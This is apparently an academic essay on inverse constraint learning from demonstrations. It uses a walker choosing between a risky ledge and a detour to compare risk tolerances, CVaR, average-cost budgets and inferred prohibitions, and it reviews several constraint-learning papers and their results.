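With random transitions, the factor 1/F holds only on average. Suppose a bus drops a walker at one of two villages with equal probability. The first has two equally good paths, one of which the candidate bars, and the second has a single path. F is ½ at the first village and 1 at the second, so at the start it is their geometric mean, 0.71. Barring the path makes journeys through the first village twice as likely and leaves the others unchanged, whereas 1/F gives a factor of 1.41 for every journey. Over many journeys, the geometric mean of the true factors approaches 1.41, but with only a few demonstrations, the candidate with the lowest F may not be the one that makes the data most likely.

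### Setting the tolerance

Lowering a tolerance can only remove options, so it never raises F. McPherson and colleagues conclude that the learner should always choose the lowest tolerance that doesn't rule out a demonstration. Their rule is

ψ(x) = the larger of (i) the highest probability of reaching x among the demonstrated actions, and (ii) a floor Ψ(x).

The floor matters only in some environments, and it doesn't matter in the first example. A walker comes to three gaps in a path and can jump each one or go round by a safe bridge. The penalty is 100 for a fall and 20 for going round, and the chances of falling are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10. The expected penalties for jumping are therefore 1, 3 and 10, so without a limit she would normally jump all three gaps. She jumps the first two and goes round the third.

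The highest risk she accepted is 0.03, so the rule gives ψ = 0.03. But any tolerance from 0.03 to just under 0.10 permits the first two jumps and rules out the third. Every tolerance in this range makes her detour at the third gap about 22,000 times as likely as it would be without a constraint, so the data don't favor 0.03 over 0.09. Choosing 0.03 is a cautious convention. A gap with a risk of 0.06 would have narrowed the range whether she jumped it or detoured.

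The rule also assumes that the refusal comes from a limit. A walker with no limit who minimises CVaR at α = 0.2 would assign the three jumps penalties of 5, 15 and 50. She would make the same choices, and the learner would wrongly infer a tolerance of 0.03.

### Why the estimate is too low, and how one mistake makes it too high

If the demonstrator has a tolerance and always respects it, she never accepts a risk above it, so the highest risk she accepts is a lower bound on her tolerance. The two are equal only if she accepts a risk exactly at the limit. Suppose her tolerance is 0.08 and the risks she accepts are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.08. The highest accepted risk then averages 0.064 over four jumps and 0.076 over nineteen. More data help only if they include risks near the limit, so a thousand jumps over a gap with a risk of 0.01 would still give an estimate of 0.01.

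*Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models* (2022) describes a similar bias in a simulated business that buys electricity and keeps a safety stock of its product. In one case, other constraints kept the stock from falling below 50, so the algorithm inferred that 50 was the owner's minimum, although the true minimum was lower. In another, the algorithm inferred the wrong degree of risk aversion because every value above about 5 led to the same decision to buy all the electricity on contract.

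An agent that uses too low an estimate gives up some gains the demonstrator would have taken, but it doesn't take risks she would have refused. A careless demonstration can make the estimate too high. If the walker once misjudges a gap with a risk of 0.40 and jumps it, the estimate becomes 0.40, and no number of later refusals lowers it. A risk-neutral agent with this tolerance would jump every gap with a risk below 0.20, the point at which jumping and going round have the same expected value.

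The choice model doesn't protect against this, because it allows for mistakes only among permitted actions and gives barred actions a probability of exactly zero. The learner could instead allow a small chance of breaking the limit by accident. Suppose the walker comes to the gap with a risk of 0.10 on 200 occasions, goes round 199 times and jumps once. If her tolerance is below 0.10 and she errs on 1% of occasions, that exact sequence has a probability of 0.99¹⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0014. If her tolerance is 0.10 or more, each of the 199 detours has a probability of about 0.000045 under the original model. A learner that allowed for accidents would therefore keep the estimate of 0.03, while the highest-risk rule gives 0.10.

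The estimate also depends on whose probabilities the learner uses. If the walker thought the second gap carried a 1% risk, she has shown only that she accepts a risk she believes is 1%. McPherson and colleagues leave this problem open and suggest studying how people's rough methods of judging probabilities affect their demonstrations.

### The floor

To keep at least one action allowed, the learner calculates the lowest probability of reaching x that any action gives in each state from which x is reachable in one step. The floor Ψ(x) is the highest of these minimum risks. If even the safest step in one state carries a 4% chance of a fall, the tolerance for falls must be at least 0.04 everywhere. The walker who accepted at most 0.03 would then get an estimate of 0.04, even if she never went near that state. With the floor, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on her true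 tolerance.

The original ledge shows how much this can matter. The earlier calculations treated crossing it as one action with a 5% risk of falling. If we describe it that way, the walker at the fork can avoid all risk by taking the detour, so the floor is 0. She never accepts any risk, so the rule gives her a tolerance of 0 for falls.

Suppose the modeller splits the crossing into two steps, so that the walker first steps onto the ledge and then walks along it. Someone already on the ledge has only one action, with a 5% risk, so the floor for falls rises to 0.05. A tolerance of 0.05 bars nothing and can't explain the detour. The learner can still explain it by barring the ledge itself, which the walker always avoided and would be certain to reach by stepping onto it. It would therefore infer a rule against the ledge instead of a low tolerance for falls, even though only the modeller's division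 of the route has changed.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that, more generally, constraints inferred through inverse constraint learning tend to cover the states from which failure is no longer avoidable, not just the failure itself. For example, a car is in such a state when it is moving too fast to stop before a wall. These states depend on the dynamics, such as how well the brakes work, so the paper warns against applying a learned constraint to a system with different dynamics. A fall from the ledge is only possible, not inevitable, but the learner would likewise bar a place that comes before the harm.

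### The grid-world test

McPherson and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated demonstrations in the grid described earlier, where one move in ten slips. The agent took the shortest route it could, apart from occasional poor choices. Some cells and actions could be off limits. The researchers fixed the tolerance at 0.25 for every dangerous cell and every candidate the learner considered.

The first constraints the learner added sharply raised the likelihood of the demonstrations, and the gains shrank after the fourth. According to the text, the learner had recovered the true constraints by the fifth step. According to the results caption, however, the fifth constraint was correct but the sixth was wrong. The learner picked a constraint on the boundary of the area the agent had visited and missed true constraints outside it. So the method worked well where the demonstrations were informative,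 but it needed to stop adding constraints at the right point.

This test shows that the learner can locate constraints, but not that it can measure a tolerance. Away from the walls, the agent behaves the same way under any tolerance between about 0.014, the chance of slipping into a dangerous cell, and 0.9, the chance of reaching one on purpose. The agent never faced a choice with a risk of 0.1 or 0.3 that would have shown where its limit lay.

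If the researchers had used their own rule to estimate the tolerance, they would have gotten about 0.014 for a dangerous cell away from the walls. The true value was 0.25, more than seventeen times as high. A proper test of the rule would need an environment with many levels of risk and demonstrators with different tolerances.

The test does illustrate one advantage of allowing a tolerance. An agent that walks past a dangerous cell often enough will sometimes slip into it. A learner that treats every visited cell as permitted would conclude from one slip that the cell was safe. With a tolerance of 0.25, the slip isn't evidence that the cell is safe, because the agent was aiming elsewhere and had accepted only a 1.4% risk.

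### Counting accidents instead

A more obvious way to study a demonstrator's risk is to count how often harm occurs. If 100 independent runs contain no accident, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is about 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce 100 accident-free runs with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Lowering this limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 accident-free runs.

Counting accidents gives an upper limit on how often the demonstrator came to harm, while the highest risk she accepted gives a lower limit on what she was willing to accept. A walker with a tolerance of 0.08 who meets only gaps with a risk of 0.01 will fall at about one gap in a hundred, so counting her falls will not reveal her tolerance. A walker who jumps a single gap with a known risk of 0.03 accepts a risk of at least 0.03, even if she lands safely. A count over whole runs also combines the risks of many steps,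 whereas ψ applies to one.

Counting violations doesn't require a model of the transition probabilities, but it fails if whoever assembled the data left out the runs that ended badly. The highest-risk rule is less sensitive to missing accidents, because the jumps that ended safely still show how much risk the demonstrator accepted, but it requires the correct transition probabilities.

Counting violations is the natural method when an engineer already knows the tolerance and wants to check a policy against it. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) takes the allowed violation probability as given and trains a policy to maximize reward within it. The procedure then estimates the policy's violation probability on new runs and accepts the policy only if an upper confidence limit is no higher than the allowed probability. Otherwise it returns "unresolved".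 With the simple limit used above and an allowed probability of 2%, 100 runs without a violation would return "unresolved", while 149 would be enough to accept the policy.

### Three probabilities that share a name

Papers on learning from demonstrations use "probability of violating the constraint" for at least three different quantities. Suppose each of them is 3%.

| What the 3% measures | What happens on a thousand journeys | What more data do |
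|---|---|---|
| The risk a walker accepts | She jumps a gap with a 3% risk every time and falls about 30 times | Show her limit more precisely, wherever it lies |
| A learner's doubt that a path is permitted | An agent using the path breaks a rule on all the journeys or on none | Remove the doubt, one way or the other |
| A walker's error rate | She jumps a gap she meant to avoid about 30 times, and falls about 3 times if its risk is 10% | Show the rate more precisely |

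The second meaning is easy to mistake for the first because both lead to plans with a "chance constraint". In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) study robots whose movements involve no randomness, and they assume that every demonstration is safe, so their demonstrators accept no risk.

The method looks for points where the demonstrator could have lowered the known cost by going further but stopped. At these points, the path must be touching the unknown constraint's boundary, and the conditions for optimality give the direction the boundary faces. The method then fits a Gaussian process to these points and directions. This statistical model gives a best estimate of the constraint at every place, with a margin of error that widens away from the data. A planner then looks for a path that satisfies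 the constraint with a chosen probability, computed for the whole path at once.

In simulations with a car and a drone, the researchers set this probability to 0.9. All five plans they show for the car, and all six for the drone among tree-like obstacles, satisfied the true constraint. The remaining 10% reflected the learner's uncertainty about where the boundary lay, which further demonstrations could reduce.

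Doubt of this kind can make an agent look risk-averse. After nine demonstrations with the car, the model's best estimate wrongly marked 0.4% of states as unsafe and 1.7% as safe. Adding a safety margin of one standard deviation cut the share wrongly marked safe to 0.3% but raised the share wrongly marked unsafe to 58.8%. Most of the additional states marked unsafe were far from the demonstrations. Someone watching an agent avoid all these states might think it had learned a very low tolerance from its teacher, even though its caution came from demonstrations that covered too little of the map.

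Three other methods also model the learner's uncertainty about the constraints, but this uncertainty doesn't show how much risk the demonstrator tolerates. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) start with a probability for each possible constraint, discard the constraints that don't fit the demonstrations and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Their robot plans paths that are safe with a chosen probability under this belief, and it updates the belief when it meets an obstacle. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the uncertainty by requesting new demonstrations where the learner is least sure. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), the learner treats the demonstrated actions as safe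 but is unsure about states that the demonstrator never visited.

A degree of belief in a rule can also be computed from a penalty. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) infers an extra penalty for each transition and converts it into a number ζ between 0 and 1, the degree of belief that the transition is forbidden. ζ rises with the size of the penalty relative to the spread of the rewards. The formula gives a ζ of about 0.27 even when the penalty is zero, so ζ is hard to interpret as a literal probability. The best match to a known set of prohibitions came from treating every transition with a ζ of at least 0.6 as banned. That threshold doesn't measure what chance of a violation the demonstrator would accept. In most of the paper's tests, one action in ten also failed at random, but this failure rate is a property of the grid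 and is unrelated to ζ.

The third quantity is the demonstrator's error rate. In the maximum causal entropy model, it depends on how much worse the alternatives are. If two permitted routes differ by 1 in expected reward, the walker takes the worse one about 27% of the time, and if they differ by 5, about 0.7% of the time. These mistakes about reward don't indicate how much danger she accepts. To account for accidental violations of a limit, the model would need a separate error rate, like the 1% in the example with 200 visits. Without it, every such accident raises the tolerance that the learner infers.

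### Average budgets

Much of the recent work on soft constraints limits expected cost rather than the probability of a violation. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an instruction to use no more than 3 units of energy on average.

A budget on average cost and a limit on violation probability are the same constraint when the cost is 1 for a harm that ends the run and 0 otherwise. For a quantity like energy, a robot can satisfy either one while violating the other. Consider a budget that averages 3 units per run and a limit that allows at most 5% of runs to exceed 3 units. A robot that uses 3.1 units on 96% of its runs and none on the rest averages 2.98, so it stays within the budget but violates the probability limit. Another robot that uses 2 units on 98% of its runs and 100 units on the remaining 2%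 satisfies the probability limit, but its average of 3.96 exceeds the budget.

A budget on average cost limits how often very large costs can occur. If costs are never negative and average at most 3, at most 30% of runs can cost 10 units or more, because a higher share would push the average above 3 even if all the other runs had zero cost. Likewise, at most 3% can cost 100 units or more. A chance constraint has no such effect, because it limits only the probability of a violation, not its severity.

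Gaurav and colleagues fix the budget beforehand and infer the cost function. They argue that fixing the budget loses nothing if the learned cost function can take any value, because doubling the costs and the budget together leaves the constraint unchanged. Their method alternates between finding the policy with the highest reward within the budget and updating the cost function. Each update raises the cost of the policies found so far as much as possible while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within the budget. If only one policy achieves the demonstrator's expected reward, the idealised procedure ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the demonstrator's. The practical version replaces one of the optimisations with an easier one and loses this guarantee.

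In four simulated tasks, the mean squared error between the inferred and true constraints was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for an earlier method. These are good results, but they again measure how well the learner locates a constraint, and the learner was given the size of the budget.

If the learner knew the costs and had to infer the budget, the obvious estimate would be the demonstrator's average cost. Like the highest accepted risk, this estimate is too low if the demonstrator had no reason to use her whole budget. But a single mistake affects it much less. One run that uses 50 units too many raises an average over 100 runs by only 0.5, whereas one reckless jump can set the estimated tolerance by itself.

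Gaurav and colleagues classify McPherson and colleagues' method as a hard-constraint method, since a per-step tolerance amounts to a list of forbidden actions once the transition probabilities are fixed. They suggest that requiring a constraint to hold with at least a set probability may be better than requiring it to hold on average, but leave this to future work. Methods that infer that probability from demonstrations still appear to be rare. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), for example, infers which states the demonstrator avoids but has the user choose the cost threshold.

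## What do methods that infer prohibitions make of a cautious demonstrator?

Many constraint methods set the tolerance to zero and infer only what is forbidden. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two bridges. In the real world, a lion sits on the lower bridge, so the expert takes the longer upper one. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there to reach the goal quickly takes the lower bridge. If the agent also sees the expert take the upper bridge, it can conclude that "for some unknown reason" it should avoid the lower one. All hard-constraint methods similarly infer that if the demonstrator didn't take an available path with a higher reward, something on that path must be forbidden.

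The example is a slightly odd one for a prohibition, because nobody has forbidden the lower bridge. The expert simply doesn't want to meet a lion. If the lion came one day in twenty, the expert would face much the same choice as the walker at the ledge, and could take the upper bridge out of caution alone. (The sums on the ledge are again the author's own arithmetic.)

### Sampling the cheaper paths

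Chou and colleagues turn the reasoning into an algorithm for cases where the cost function and dynamics are known. Every physically possible trajectory with the same start and goal as a demonstration but a lower cost must break the unknown constraint, since otherwise an optimal demonstrator would have preferred it. The algorithm collects examples of these lower-cost trajectories by hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one, picks a random direction, moves a random distance without leaving the set of such trajectories, and repeats.

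It then divides the space into cells and labels each one 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. Every cell that a demonstration passes through must be labeled 0, and every lower-cost trajectory must pass through at least one cell labeled 1. An integer program, which searches over whole-number assignments, finds labels that meet both conditions.

A long trajectory that outperforms the demonstration is weak evidence, because any of its cells could be the unsafe one. The algorithm therefore also samples trajectories that copy the demonstration except at a single point, which must then be the unsafe one. It then labels each cell safe in turn and checks whether any labelling of the other cells is consistent with the trajectories. If none is, the cell is "guaranteed unsafe".

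The lower-cost paths add a lot of information. In a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, four demonstrations alone left 256 possible unsafe sets, and adding the lower-cost paths left three. No task could have distinguished among those three, because no lower-cost path went through only one of the two doubtful cells. Chou and colleagues also prove that, in discrete time, the method can identify with certainty only an outer layer of the unsafe region, no deeper than the system can travel in one time step.

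A walker who has no rule and minimises CVaR at α = 0.2 takes the detour, which costs 10. The ledge has an expected cost of 5, or 0 if the learner's model leaves out falls. Both are less than 10, so the algorithm has to assign a 1 to at least one cell on the ledge route. If she has walked every other cell of that route on other journeys, the algorithm labels the ledge "guaranteed unsafe", although no constraint exists.

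The method's allowance for imperfect demonstrators doesn't prevent this. Chou and colleagues let a demonstration cost up to 1 + δ times as much as the best permitted trajectory, so they treat another trajectory as certainly unsafe only if it costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. In a test with people steering a simulated car, they set this threshold at 90% of the demonstration's cost. In the ledge example, the threshold would be 9, well above the direct route's cost of 5. To attribute the detour to imperfection, the method would need a δ of at least 1, which assumes a demonstrator so careless that her trajectory might cost twice as much as necessary. With a δ that large, the method would also miss almost any real constraint.

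### Scoring a ban by likelihood

As described earlier, Scobee and Sastry repeatedly add the ban that most raises the likelihood of the demonstrations. In the deterministic setting, the demonstrator chooses a trajectory τ with probability

P(τ | C) = exp(β r(τ)) / Z_C if C permits τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here r(τ) is the total reward, β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks high-reward trajectories, and Z_C is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over the trajectories that C permits. If a ban removes trajectories with total probability q, each remaining trajectory becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely, so the best ban removes the most probability without ruling out a demonstration. Liu and colleagues give a form of the objective that also penalizes the size of the constraint set, which discourages bans that barely raise the likelihood of the demonstrations.

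Checking every state-action pair is impractical when states are continuous, so *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains a neural network ζ(s, a) to output values near 1 for permitted pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. An agent first learns to earn as much reward as it can within the current constraint. The update then raises ζ on the pairs in the demonstrations and lowers it on the pairs the agent visits. An extra term pulls all the outputs towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. With our walker as the demonstrator, the agent keeps trying the ledge and she never does, so the update lowers ζ there until the agent stops, whatever her reason for staying away.

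### Ten detours

Suppose a hillside has many routes, and the model without constraints gives the routes over a ledge a combined probability of 0.4. Ten demonstrations all avoid the ledge. Adding a ban on the ledge to the model makes each demonstration 1/0.6 times as likely, and all ten together about 165 times as likely.

The constraint methods above don't consider a model in which the demonstrator has no rule but dislikes risk. In this model, she takes a ledge route with probability 0.02 and otherwise chooses among the remaining routes in the same proportions as before. Each demonstration is then 0.98/0.6 times as likely as under the first model.

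| Model of the demonstrator | Probability of a ledge route | Likelihood of the ten demonstrations, relative to the first model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, no ban | 0.4 | 1 |
| Risk-averse, no ban | 0.02 | 135 |
| Risk-neutral, ledge banned | 0 | 165 |

The data favour the ban over risk aversion by only 1.22 to 1, so someone who started with even odds between the two would give the ban a probability of about 55%. A learner that compares only the first and last rows gets odds of 165 to 1 and adds the ban. Nearly all of that factor is evidence against a risk-neutral demonstrator who is free to use the ledge, and a cautious demonstrator explains the data almost as well as the ban does.

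It takes about 149 such demonstrations, with no crossings, to favour the ban by 20 to 1. That number depends heavily on how cautious the alternative demonstrator is. At the original fork, the walker who gives a fall a penalty of 500 takes the ledge about three times in ten million, so telling her apart from a rule-follower at the same odds would take almost ten million detours.

A crossing settles the matter much faster. A demonstrator with a 2% chance of using the ledge on each journey will, more likely than not, use it at least once in 35 journeys, and a single voluntary crossing reduces the likelihood of an exceptionless ban to zero. Being blown onto the ledge by a gust of wind would not refute a ban, and neither would crossing in an emergency if the rule allows for emergencies.

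But these algorithms can't infer from the crossing that she is cautious, because caution isn't among their hypotheses. They drop the ledge from the candidates and look for something else to ban. If she reached the ledge by an unusual path that time, for example, the learner can ban the usual path instead. Chou and colleagues' integer program would do the same or, if no unvisited cell were left to ban, find no solution. That failure would at least be a sign that something in the model was wrong.

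### What the inference depends on

When the demonstrator avoids a lower-cost trajectory, the learner can infer that it is forbidden only if she ranks trajectories by the same number the learner uses. For that, the learner must know her costs, including how bad she thinks a fall would be, and she must be risk-neutral about them. If either condition fails, the learner can conclude only that the ledge is forbidden or that it is worse for her than the learner's figure of 5.

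The reasoning would still work with a different ranking. A learner given the information that she minimises CVaR at α = 0.2 would assign the ledge a cost of 25, so it would not infer a ban from a detour with a cost of 10. If a firmer ledge had a fall probability of 0.01, its CVaR would be only 5, and a detour there would be good evidence of a rule (again assuming that the learner has the right penalty for a fall). Hard-constraint inference could therefore handle a risk-averse demonstrator in principle, but it needs her risk attitude beforehand, and the method that Singh and colleagues use to infer risk attitudes needs her constraints beforehand.

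Risk attitude makes no difference in a world without chance. Chou and colleagues work with deterministic dynamics, so their conclusions are sound for a cautious demonstrator as long as her world was also deterministic. The false ban on the ledge comes from applying their method to a world with chance.

### Two methods from 2026

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) extends the approach to unknown dynamics. It models a demonstrator who maximises expected reward subject to a constraint that must hold with probability 1. Each action has only one possible result, so the model cannot represent risk aversion.

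The method first fits a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations. It then alters the demonstrator's actions at random over 24 steps, predicts the results, and keeps the variants that would have earned more than her own actions, counting an estimate of later rewards. These serve as artificial examples of forbidden behaviour. A lemma supports this step by showing that if the demonstrator's trajectory is globally optimal and the predictions are exact, a variant that earns more must break the constraint somewhere. Zhang and colleagues describe these conditions as sufficient and don't expect them to hold exactly in practice. A second part of the training uses the conditions for optimality along the demonstrations.

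They tested the method on five simulated robot tasks with hidden constraints, such as a speed limit. The agents broke the constraints 34.6% to 96.8% less often than agents trained with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also uses recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions in four mazes was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE.

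Zhang and colleagues also checked the central step directly and found that between 92% and 100% of the variants the method kept, depending on the task, actually broke the constraint. This is good evidence that the inference works when a constraint exists and the demonstrator has no other concerns. But every task had a constraint, so the result is little evidence of how often the method would wrongly infer one from a demonstrator who was only cautious.

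Their results depend heavily on knowing the reward. In one experiment, replacing the true reward with a neural network's estimate raised the average number of violations on all five tasks, to between 1.9 and 5.8 times its previous level (author's arithmetic). Also training the network to match the slope of the true reward lowered the number again, but that requires knowing the slope.

Inferring the dynamics also brings back the earlier problem of the ledge. If a walker always stays off it, the recordings contain no falls, so the ledge looks safe, and the method would then add it to its examples of forbidden behaviour.

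*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ(s) that a state s comes from the demonstrations. The agent receives a penalty of log φ(s), which is close to zero in familiar states and large in unfamiliar ones, and the algorithm also limits the value it assigns to unfamiliar states. It doesn't check whether a path the demonstrator didn't take was better. It treats the ledge as unsafe because she never went there, whether she was obeying a rule, avoiding a risk or heading somewhere else.

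The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks. The table gives average cost, which counts safety violations, followed by average reward. VICRL is an earlier method that infers a probability distribution over constraints.

| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Agent without constraints | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 34.2 / 5.3 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 49.2 / 27.5 | 0 / 11.4 |
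| Circle inside a boundary | 29.3 / 27.1 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 392.2 / 58.8 | 0 / 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 70.1 / −3.8 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 299.3 / 19.5 | 0 / 14.1 |
| Push an object | 57.2 / −0.6 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 245.4 / 1.5 | 0 / 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 92% compared with the agent without constraints, but it also lost more than half the reward on every task. On the last two tasks its reward was negative, while the human demonstrators earned a positive reward with no violations. VICRL, a constraint-inference method, had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks (by a negligible margin on the last), although the paper's conclusion claims that SafeQIL's costs are consistently lower than those of such methods.

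More demonstrations often made the results worse. With eight times as many, SafeQIL's cost rose from 34.2 to 43.9 on the first task and from 57.2 to 77.3 on the last. The researchers suspect that people's strategies drifted between recording sessions, so that they took conflicting actions in similar states. Nobody measured whether the demonstrators also became bolder or more careful over time. If they did, the learner was fitting one boundary to demonstrations made with different attitudes to risk.

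### Is a false prohibition at least safe?

At the original fork, mistaking caution for a rule is better than mistaking a rule for caution, because an agent that makes the second mistake may break the rule. An agent that wrongly stays off the ledge incurs a penalty of 10 when it could have averaged 5, but it never falls.

The reply fails when the permitted route is the more dangerous one. Suppose the detour crosses a stream, and after heavy rain the crossing has a probability q of an accident as bad as a fall from the ledge. For q up to 0.2, the walker with α = 0.2 assigns the detour a cost of 10 + 500q. Her cost for the ledge is still 25, so she takes the ledge once q exceeds 0.03. An agent that has learned a ban on the ledge keeps taking the detour. At q = 0.2, it has an accident on one journey in five, compared with one in twenty on the ledge.

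Similarly, careful drivers rarely use the gravel verge, so a learning algorithm might well infer that driving on it is prohibited. But a careful driver will use it to avoid a lorry coming round the bend on the wrong side.

Zhang and colleagues trained one version of their method on the artificial examples alone, and the constraint it learned was so strict that it rejected every transition in a separate set of recordings. On three tasks, the resulting agents seldom or never broke the real constraint, mostly because they did very little. On the other two, they broke it more often than agents trained with the full method, on 163 steps per thousand instead of 15 on one task and 17 instead of 3 on the other, probably because a constraint that rejects everything leaves an agent with no examples to learn from. The full method was less extreme but still too strict on all five tasks. On one of them,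 it accepted 24% of the recorded transitions when the true constraint allowed 45%.

Chou and colleagues use the word "conservative" for the opposite policy. Their conservative estimate contains only the cells that every consistent labelling marks as unsafe, so it tends to forbid too little. Whether it is safer to forbid too little or too much depends on what the agent will do instead. A false ban is harmless if some permitted option is always at least as safe as the banned one. A hiker at a fork usually has such an option because they can turn back, but a car in fast traffic may not, since it often can't stop.

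## Which further observations would tell the explanations apart?

On the hillside with many routes, ten detours favoured a ban over caution by only 1.22 to 1, since a cautious walker and a rule-follower would nearly always do the same thing there. More of the same observations would teach the learner slowly. It is usually faster to change the fork so that the two walkers choose differently. (The sums on the ledge and the other invented examples are again the author's own arithmetic.)

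### Five altered forks

An experimenter can change the probability p of a fall from the ledge, its cost L and the cost d of the detour. Five hypothetical walkers all take the detour at the original fork. The first minimises CVaR at α = 0.2, the second counts a fall as five times as bad as it is, and the third refuses any action with more than a 2% chance of a fall. The fourth obeys a rule against any chance of a fall, and the fifth obeys a rule against being on the ledge. Within their limits and rules, the last three minimise expected cost. The numbers beside the choices are the costs the walkers assign to the ledge, for comparison with d.

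| Fork | p, L, d | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Fivefold penalty | Tolerance, ψ = 0.02 | No chance of a fall | Never on the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05, 100, 10 | 25, detour | 25, detour | barred, detour | detour | detour |
| A: firmer ledge | 0.01, 100, 10 | 5, ledge | 5, ledge | 1, ledge | detour | detour |
| B: costlier detour | 0.05, 100, 40 | 25, ledge | 25, ledge | barred, detour | detour | detour |
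| C: rare but terrible fall | 0.01, 800, 10 | 40, detour | 40, detour | 8, ledge | detour | detour |
| D: likely fall, worse detour | 0.5, 100, 150 | 100, ledge | 250, detour | barred, detour | detour | detour |
| E: safety net | 0, 100, 10 | 0, ledge | 0, ledge | 0, ledge | ledge | detour |

Fork A makes the danger small. Once p is low enough, anyone who weighs danger against cost will cross, as will anyone with a positive tolerance, but both prohibitions still apply. With L = 100 and d = 10, the first three walkers all switch to crossing at p = 0.02, so varying only the probability would never tell these three apart.

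Fork B keeps the danger the same but raises the cost of the detour. The first two walkers will take the detour to avoid the ledge only if it costs 25 or less. The walker with a tolerance will take it at any cost, because a 5% chance of a fall exceeds her tolerance.

Fork C makes the fall much worse but keeps it unlikely. A tolerance limits only the probability of a fall, so the severity matters to this walker only through her expected cost, which is 8. The test tells the explanations apart whenever p is within the tolerance and d lies between pL and pL/α, here between 8 and 40.

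Fork D separates CVaR from the multiplied penalty, because a multiplied penalty can assign a gamble more than its worst cost, which is 100, and no coherent risk measure can. The probability of a fall has to be above α, and d has to lie between L and 5pL. The detour is then worse than the fall itself, which is hard to arrange outside a game. An experimenter could instead offer two bad ledges, one with a 30% chance of a fall and a toll of 1, and the other with a 60% chance and no toll. The CVaR walker assigns them 101 and 100 and takes the more dangerous one, while the walker with the fivefold penalty assigns them 151 and 300 and pays the toll. This version tests only pure CVaR, because someone who also gives a little weight to the expected cost would pay the toll too.

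Fork E removes the danger and leaves the place. Only someone who objects to the ledge itself still goes round.

### When α, k and ψ are unknown

The table assumes the learner already knows how cautious each walker would be. But if no prohibition explains the original detour, the learner can infer from it only that α is below 0.5, that the penalty multiplier k is above 2, or that ψ is below 0.05. Each new answer then rules out some of these values, and sometimes a whole explanation.

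| Fork | What remains if she takes the ledge | What remains if she takes the detour |
|---|---|---|
| A | α above 0.1; k below 10; ψ of at least 0.01 | α below 0.1; k above 10; ψ below 0.01; either prohibition |
| B | α above 0.125; k below 8 | α below 0.125; k above 8; any ψ below 0.05; either prohibition |
| C | ψ of at least 0.01 | any α below 0.5; any k above 2; ψ below 0.01; either prohibition |
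| D | any α below 0.5; k below 3 | k above 3; any ψ below 0.05; either prohibition |
| E | everything except the ban on the ledge | only the ban on the ledge |

A learner can usually infer more from a crossing than from a detour. If a walker goes round at the original fork but crosses at fork C, no value of α or k can explain both choices, and neither can any other risk-averse utility function. Let h(z) be her disutility of a cost z, where h(0) = 0 and h gets steeper as z grows. She went round at the original fork, so 0.05 × h(100) exceeds h(10), which means h(100) is more than 20 times h(10). Because h gets steeper, h(800) is at least 8 times h(100), and so more than 160 times h(10). The ledge at fork C would then have an expected disutility of more than 1.6 × h(10), and she would go round there too.

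A detour at fork A cannot prove that a walker forbids herself any chance of a fall, because a smaller α, a larger k or a smaller ψ would also explain it. Lowering p further narrows the ranges of α, k and ψ that would explain the detour, without eliminating them. A detour at fork E rules out every version of the first four explanations.

Some of the forks could be better designed. At fork D, for example, a crossing doesn't rule out values of k between 2 and 3. It would if p were raised to 0.9, because any k above 2 would then give the ledge a cost of more than 180, compared with 150 for the detour.

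### Choices that depend on the past

An experimenter can also leave the fork as it is and change what happened before it. Under most utility functions, a walker's choice depends on her total so far, as in the choice between €50 and a gamble. The exponential utility U(x) = −exp(−λx) is an exception. If she has already earned w, then

U(w + x) = exp(−λw) · U(x),

so her earnings multiply the expected utility of every option by the same positive number and leave the ranking unchanged. A choice that changes with earnings is evidence for some other utility function, but a choice that doesn't change is no evidence against expected utility in general.

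Coherent measures can go either way. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, model a long series of decisions by applying a risk measure at every step. The best policy in their model depends only on the present state, even when the agent could use its whole history. A walker who minimises the CVaR of a whole day's cost is different. Her measure has the form

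CVaR_α(Z) = min over r of { r + E[max(0, Z − r)]/α },

where the best r is the VaR of the day's cost. Suppose she makes her plan in the morning and keeps to it. Once the day has cost her more than r, every further unit of cost counts equally, so she minimises expected cost and crosses the original ledge. If she instead starts her calculation afresh at each fork, her past costs are the same for every option and have no effect.

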